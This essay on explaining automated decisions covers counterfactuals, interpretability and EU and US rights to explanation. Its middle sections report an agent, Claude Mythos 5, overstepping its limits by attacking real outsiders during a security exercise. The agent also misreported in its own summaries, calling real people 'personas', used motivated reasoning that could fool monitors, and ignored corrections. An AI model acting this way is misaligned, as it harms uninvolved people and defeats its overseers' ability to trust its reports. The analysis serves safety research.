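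Ordinary software could do this job better than the model. Once a program finds that 150 gives high risk and 100 gives low risk, it can test the midpoint and keep halving the gap. Six more reruns would find the limit to the nearest whole number, if there is only one limit and the model answers consistently. The bank should therefore get its counterfactuals by rerunning the agent, and treat any that the agent writes as guesses to check.

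### Intervening on a model's internal states

Reruns with different inputs can't settle every question about how a model reaches its answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave a simple example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

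The researchers found a different method inside the model. One path estimated the total at around 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The model combined the two to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Claude's explanation was a correct account of how to add, which it had presumably learned from human writing, but it did not describe how Claude had added these numbers. Artosis faced the same problem when he tried to explain AlphaStar's extra workers.

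Changing the numbers could not have revealed the difference. If both methods always give the right total, they agree on every counterfactual about the inputs. The only way to tell them apart is to look at the intermediate steps, as with the two loan programs that ran the income and debt tests in different orders.

Researchers do this by leaving the input alone and changing something inside the model. In symbols, they look for an internal variable *h* for which

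$$m_{h\leftarrow h'}(x)\neq m(x)$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the model's normal answer to the input *x*, and the left-hand side is its answer to the same input when the researchers set *h* to *h*′. If Lindsey and colleagues' account of addition is right, suppressing the last-digit path should produce an answer of about the right size with an unreliable final digit. A different result would be evidence against the account.

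This evidence is also counterfactual, because it shows what the answer would have been if an internal step had gone differently. It therefore identifies a cause under Woodward's definition, as the bank's rerun at £45,000 does. So counterfactuals differ from why-explanations partly because they cover a few changes to the inputs, while why-explanations organise many counterfactuals about the intermediate steps into a rule.

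Such pictures are still hard to obtain. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Reading a model's internal activity without changing it is quicker but shows less. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that patterns linked to concealment were active while a model described covering its tracks as innocent tidying. This casts doubt on the stated reason but doesn't establish that those patterns caused the action.

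### What a log recorded about an agent's misconduct

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to find out why an agent had attacked a real person. AISI had asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards Anthropic normally applies to its widely released models were off.

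AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

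The log showed what the agent had done and in what order. It also included the agent's stated reason: Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", or invented characters in the exercise. If that explanation was right, the agent had made an innocent mistake about who was real. That would be reassuring, because AISI could prevent such a mistake by giving future agents better information.

But the agent wrote part of the log itself. An agent on a long task can't keep everything in context, so it periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that this agent's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. Anyone who read it as a plain what-explanation would have accepted the agent's false account of the situation along with the facts. A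 record of commands and their results does not have this weakness, but it is much longer and harder to follow.

### Replaying the decision with different information

If the innocent explanation was right, the agent should have stopped once it had clear information that the developer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this counterfactual by going back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replacing the misleading words in its summary with neutral ones, and letting it continue. Another program simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing the agent did in the replay could reach a real person.

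The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary. Some stated that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that the agent was on the real internet, or that the developer was outside the authorised targets. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Each replay ran for up to 50 further turns.

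Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that included every clarification. If its true rate of continuing were below about 89%, this result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The replays therefore rule out the explanation that the agent attacked only because it had no indication that the developer was real.

The agent continued in far fewer replays, only three of 25, when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to its summary. The section repeated the earlier clarifications that the developers were real and out of scope, but it also ordered the agent to leave them alone and undo any earlier action against them. This order probably accounts for most of the drop. The result is useful to anyone who deploys such an agent, but three failures in 25 is a high rate for a direct prohibition. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would normally put such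 an order in the agent's main instructions rather than its summary.

The replay changed the agent's information, but not necessarily its beliefs. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers paused after every turn and asked the agent about the developer. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the developer was simulated. Another model reviewed what the agent had seen in the meantime and judged that it counted against this answer in 18 of the 25 runs and supported it in one. The false belief may therefore have helped cause the attack, even though the missing facts did not. To test this, researchers would have to change the belief directly by intervening on the model's internal states.

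The replays also began with the attack under way and a summary that still contained plans for continuing it, so they can't show whether the same clarifications would have stopped Mythos 5 from choosing this target. A separate set of 100 simulated exercises gives some evidence about that. The agents started with a record of failed attempts at their assigned target, and Mythos 5 then tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs.

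### Answers that did not match actions

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the agent the same edited summaries and, instead of letting it continue, asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it attacked when the researchers let it continue from summaries like these, so predictions based on its answers would have been badly wrong.

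Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same mismatch. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models, all Anthropic's.

Mythos 5's reasons for calling the developer simulated were often poor. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested. The most common was that the developer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers also have. Another was the circular argument that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route the agent had chosen must be part of it. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

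Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the agent to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They argue that lack of ability isn't the cause, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such mistakes. The one-sidedness is more persuasive evidence, since a merely careless agent should sometimes have been wrong in the other direction. But "motivated reasoning" describes a pattern in the reasoning and doesn't explain how the model produced it.

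In many replays, the model attacked without considering real-world harm in its chain of thought, so a reader would have found no excuse for the attack there. The chain of thought considered such harm in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

A chain of thought like this can also mislead the software developers use to monitor their agents. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. They still say they could not have understood the AISI incident without the chain of thought. They drew the hypothesis about simulated targets from it and tested that hypothesis with the replays.

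### What the replays left unexplained

The 100 simulated exercises show why a good record of behaviour is not enough for prediction. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 ever attempted to deliver an attack on an outsider. But when GPT-5.5 held back, its chain of thought mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If these reasons are faithful, GPT-5.5 is more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack when the obstacles disappear. The absence of attacks doesn't show this difference, and a test with the obstacles removed would be better evidence of it than either model's stated reasons.

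The newer Claude models' good behaviour may be due to better training by Anthropic or to a greater ability to recognise when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the good behaviour to better training, because awareness of being tested rose at the same time.

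Intervening on a model's internal states could help to show whether it behaves well because of better training or because it recognises the test. Researchers would suppress the activity that represents "this is a test" and see whether the model still behaved well. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes Anthropic's use of this technique on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. If a newer model attacked more often with the activity suppressed, its restraint would depend at least partly on recognising the test. If it attacked no more often, better training would become the more likely explanation, though the model might also have recognised the test in some way the researchers had failed to suppress.

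Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This judges the conduct without explaining it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in training, which may have favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. A direct test would require training a similar model without that incentive and giving it the same exercise. Replaying the finished model can show how it responds to new information, but not how it came to respond that way.

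## What the law accepts as an explanation of an automated decision

The researchers who replayed Mythos 5's attack had access to the model and its records, but a loan applicant usually has neither and learns only what the bank chooses to reveal or the law requires it to. European and American law differ on how much a company must explain to someone it refuses.

### The legal case for counterfactuals

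Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly to avoid a legal dispute. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and lets them contest such decisions and ask for a human to intervene. Lawyers disagreed about whether this gave anyone a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and Wachter and colleagues thought it did not. The GDPR mentions an explanation only in recital 71, and recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities also described a duty to give general information rather than to explain a particular decision.

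Wachter and colleagues also saw practical obstacles. A modern model can contain millions of interacting variables, which few applicants could follow. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and other customers' data, and to stop people from gaming the system. A bank can compute and send a counterfactual without revealing its formula, its weights or anyone else's records. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted companies to provide counterfactuals on request, for favourable decisions as well as refusals, even where a human had taken part.

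Wachter and colleagues' best argument concerns errors in the data. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate records about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues read it as not requiring a company to say which records influenced a decision. Someone might have to check tens of thousands of items to find the one that affected the decision, whereas a counterfactual about income directs them to the income record. They can then object that the figure is wrong without knowing why the system considers income.

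The argument works less well for someone whose data are correct, such as the woman whose bank required a higher income from women than from men. The counterfactual about income would lead her to check her record, find it accurate and perhaps conclude that she had no grounds for complaint.

### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Wachter and colleagues' reading of the GDPR but left room for their proposal. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the court in Vienna that later heard her case, the information she received suggested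 that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency sent nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done its duty, so CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that the agency had to give her the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

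The Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, however complex its system is. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions, and that they can't do so properly unless they first understand the reasons.

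But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company can't meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The Court then described counterfactual information without using the term. For profiling like CK's, it said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Counterfactuals may therefore be sufficient, but the Court left that decision to the national judges. It made the remark while discussing how clear the information has to be. Its formal answer, at the end of the judgment, requires companies to explain the procedure and principles and does not mention changes in the data.

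CK's case shows why a counterfactual may not be enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result the agency gave her, the agency would have to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result. The agency might truthfully tell her that she would have got the contract if she had lived at another address, but she still wouldn't know why it had sent her a good score.

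Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception. Secrecy is therefore a weaker reason for preferring counterfactuals than it was in 2017, although a company that gives an adequate counterfactual may avoid a long dispute over its formula.

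### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a more explicit right to an explanation. Under Article 86, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the decision's "main elements". The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists the assessment of loan applications among the high-risk uses.

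An explanation of the system's role could mostly describe what happened, for example that the system scored the application and a member of staff confirmed the refusal. Explaining the "main elements" of the decision seems to require something closer to a reason. Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals, so a court would have to decide whether a counterfactual could convey the main elements of a refusal.

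A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 can be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, though it acknowledges that the article may then add little. One difference is that the GDPR right discussed in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 can also help someone whose application a loan officer refused after reading the system's output.

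It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as lending, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The right to explanation is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, and the Omnibus does not amend or postpone Article 86. On paper, the article has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

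A lender could still argue that it does not yet have to give an explanation. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act, so no lending system might legally count as high-risk before December 2027. The lender could also rely on the amended Article 111, which applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. A bank that installed its system in 2026 might claim this exemption for years, and a court would have to decide whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Neither argument is certain to succeed, because Article 86 gives a right to the person affected and its start date has not been postponed. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

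### Principal reasons in American credit law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons, or that the applicant has a right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B limits the lender's duty to say why. The lender has to name the factors that counted against the applicant, but need not explain how or why they did. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Like the "because" sentences in the Dublin experiments, such a reason gives an input but not the rule applied to it.

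The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, has issued two statements on how the duty applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. A later circular, CFPB (2023), adds that these lenders may not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if those reasons do not accurately reflect the real ones.

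The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses AI still has to give specific principal reasons. But lenders and applicants can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current position on what counts as specific. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, quickly published a paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance.

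### Two answers in one refusal letter

A principal reason and a counterfactual can point to different factors even when both are correct. Suppose an American lender scores applicants on three factors and requires a total of 100 points. An applicant has an income of $60,000, a one-year credit history, and debts of $24,000, which is 40% of her income.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who only just passed | Average for all applicants |
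|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 35 | 18 |
| Debt as a share of income | 25 | 30 | 36 |
| Income | 60 | 35 | 30 |
| Total | 95 | 100 | 84 |

The commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. It suggests, for example, comparing the applicant with people who only just passed and naming the factors on which she scores furthest below their average. She is 25 points below that average on credit history and five points below on debt, so the principal reason is credit history.

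The counterfactual search looks for the easiest way to gain five points. If debts of 30% of income earn 30 points, she could reach 100 by paying off $6,000. A longer credit history would also help, but she can't get one quickly, so a search that favours feasible changes will report the debt reduction. The lender could truthfully write: "We refused your application mainly because of your credit history. If you had owed $6,000 less, we would have approved it."

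The sentence about debt is better for recourse, because an applicant who learned only the principal reason might think she could only wait. But the principal reason is better for finding an error. If the lender's records omitted a credit card she had held for eight years, the words "credit history" would prompt her to check the records, whereas the sentence about debt would prompt her to pay off $6,000 that may not have been a problem.

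The principal reason also depends on a choice by the lender, much as a counterfactual depends on the cost function. The commentary suggests a second method, which compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The average applicant here has a short credit history and few debts, perhaps because many applicants are young. She is now 8 points below average on history and 11 below on debt, so debt becomes the principal reason for the same refusal.

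### What people receive in practice

There is little evidence on what real notices contain or whether people can use them. In the best-documented case, CK won a final ruling in 2019 but was still in court more than five years later over what the agency had to tell her. Court cases probably make ordinary practice look worse than it is, though, because people who receive a good explanation rarely need to sue.

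The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, is also pessimistic. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) states that people get no insight into why obscure algorithms decided as they did, and therefore can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. This is an advocacy group's position, not a measurement. Getting no reason and being unable to challenge a decision are also separate problems, because a person might receive a reason and still be unable to act on it.

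How useful an explanation is depends partly on what happens after a complaint. Wachter and colleagues describe four procedures that the GDPR might allow. A human could decide the case afresh without the algorithm, or could decide it after considering the algorithm's result and the person's objections. The algorithm could also decide again, with or without a human checking the data and the process. They point out that under the first procedure, an explanation of the original decision has no practical effect on the new one. It might still help the person judge whether a complaint is worth the trouble.

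### Can there be a right to reasons?

A philosophical objection is that people want explanations for purposes that automated systems may be unable to serve. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, starts from these purposes, which are to make decisions transparent, check whether they are fair, let people control their own affairs, and detect wider harm to society. She accepts that naming a factor that made a difference to a decision at least partly explains it, but argues that this is not always enough.

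In her example, a lender turns down a mortgage application and tells the applicant that a lack of long-term loan history made a difference. The applicant might ask why loan history matters. It may indicate responsible use of credit, or it may count only because wealthier people tend to have it. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality, but the counterfactual is the same in both cases. Even the full causal rule, with its threshold, would not show which justification the lender had.

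Wachter and colleagues regard this further question as desirable but not strictly necessary for contesting a decision. They have in mind an applicant whose income record is wrong, and who can contest the decision with the counterfactual alone. Taylor has in mind an applicant whose record is correct but who doubts that the factor should count. That applicant needs more than the counterfactual to contest the decision.

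Taylor raises three difficulties for a right to explanation. First, it may be hard to identify which factors made a difference to a complex system's decision. Second, asking a system for its reasons may not make sense, since it has no motives. She compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on you. Third, a right strong enough to serve all its purposes would require companies to be far more open than bank managers or actuaries ever had to be. She argues that showing explanations would be good to have doesn't establish a right to them, because one must also justify the burden that right would put on others.

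The difficulty of extracting factors seems overstated for ordinary credit models, since a lender can change the inputs and rerun even an opaque model. The objection is stronger for Baron's complete list of causes, which may not be feasible to compute, and for language-model agents, whose answers can vary between runs.

Taylor considers one reply to the problem of motives: a system can have reasons by proxy, namely those of the organisation that uses it. She answers that organisations often keep their reasons secret. But the law can overcome secrecy, as the ruling on trade secrets shows. A harder case is a pattern that the model learned from past data and nobody chose. The lender can then say only that people with longer loan histories repaid more often. This is a poor justification, but the applicant can dispute it.

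For decades, American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for their decisions, which partly answers the concern that explaining decisions is too burdensome. The answer is only partial because the requirement covers one industry and does not make lenders justify the factors they use.

Other philosophers disagree about how much explanation to demand. Taylor reports Seth Lazar's argument that automated systems exercise power over people, who must be able to tell whether that power is legitimate and need explanations to do so. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh would hold these systems to a higher standard of transparency than humans. Alex London argues the opposite for medicine, where doctors already rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. A patient may reasonably accept such a treatment on the evidence of trials, but a refused borrower has less reason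 to accept a lender's average accuracy, which does not show that the lender has her records right.

Taylor herself proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes. She argues that if a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist judicial policies, that is enough to justify a political response, however the system works internally. This would work well against the bank that required a higher income from women. An auditor who compared men and women on similar incomes would see the difference in approval rates, even if every refusal letter mentioned only income.

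Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve each of the purposes of explanations. Such a focus would probably serve individual control worst. Even if CK had learned that Dun & Bradstreet's scores were accurate and fair on average, she would not have known why an operator thought she couldn't pay €10 a month.
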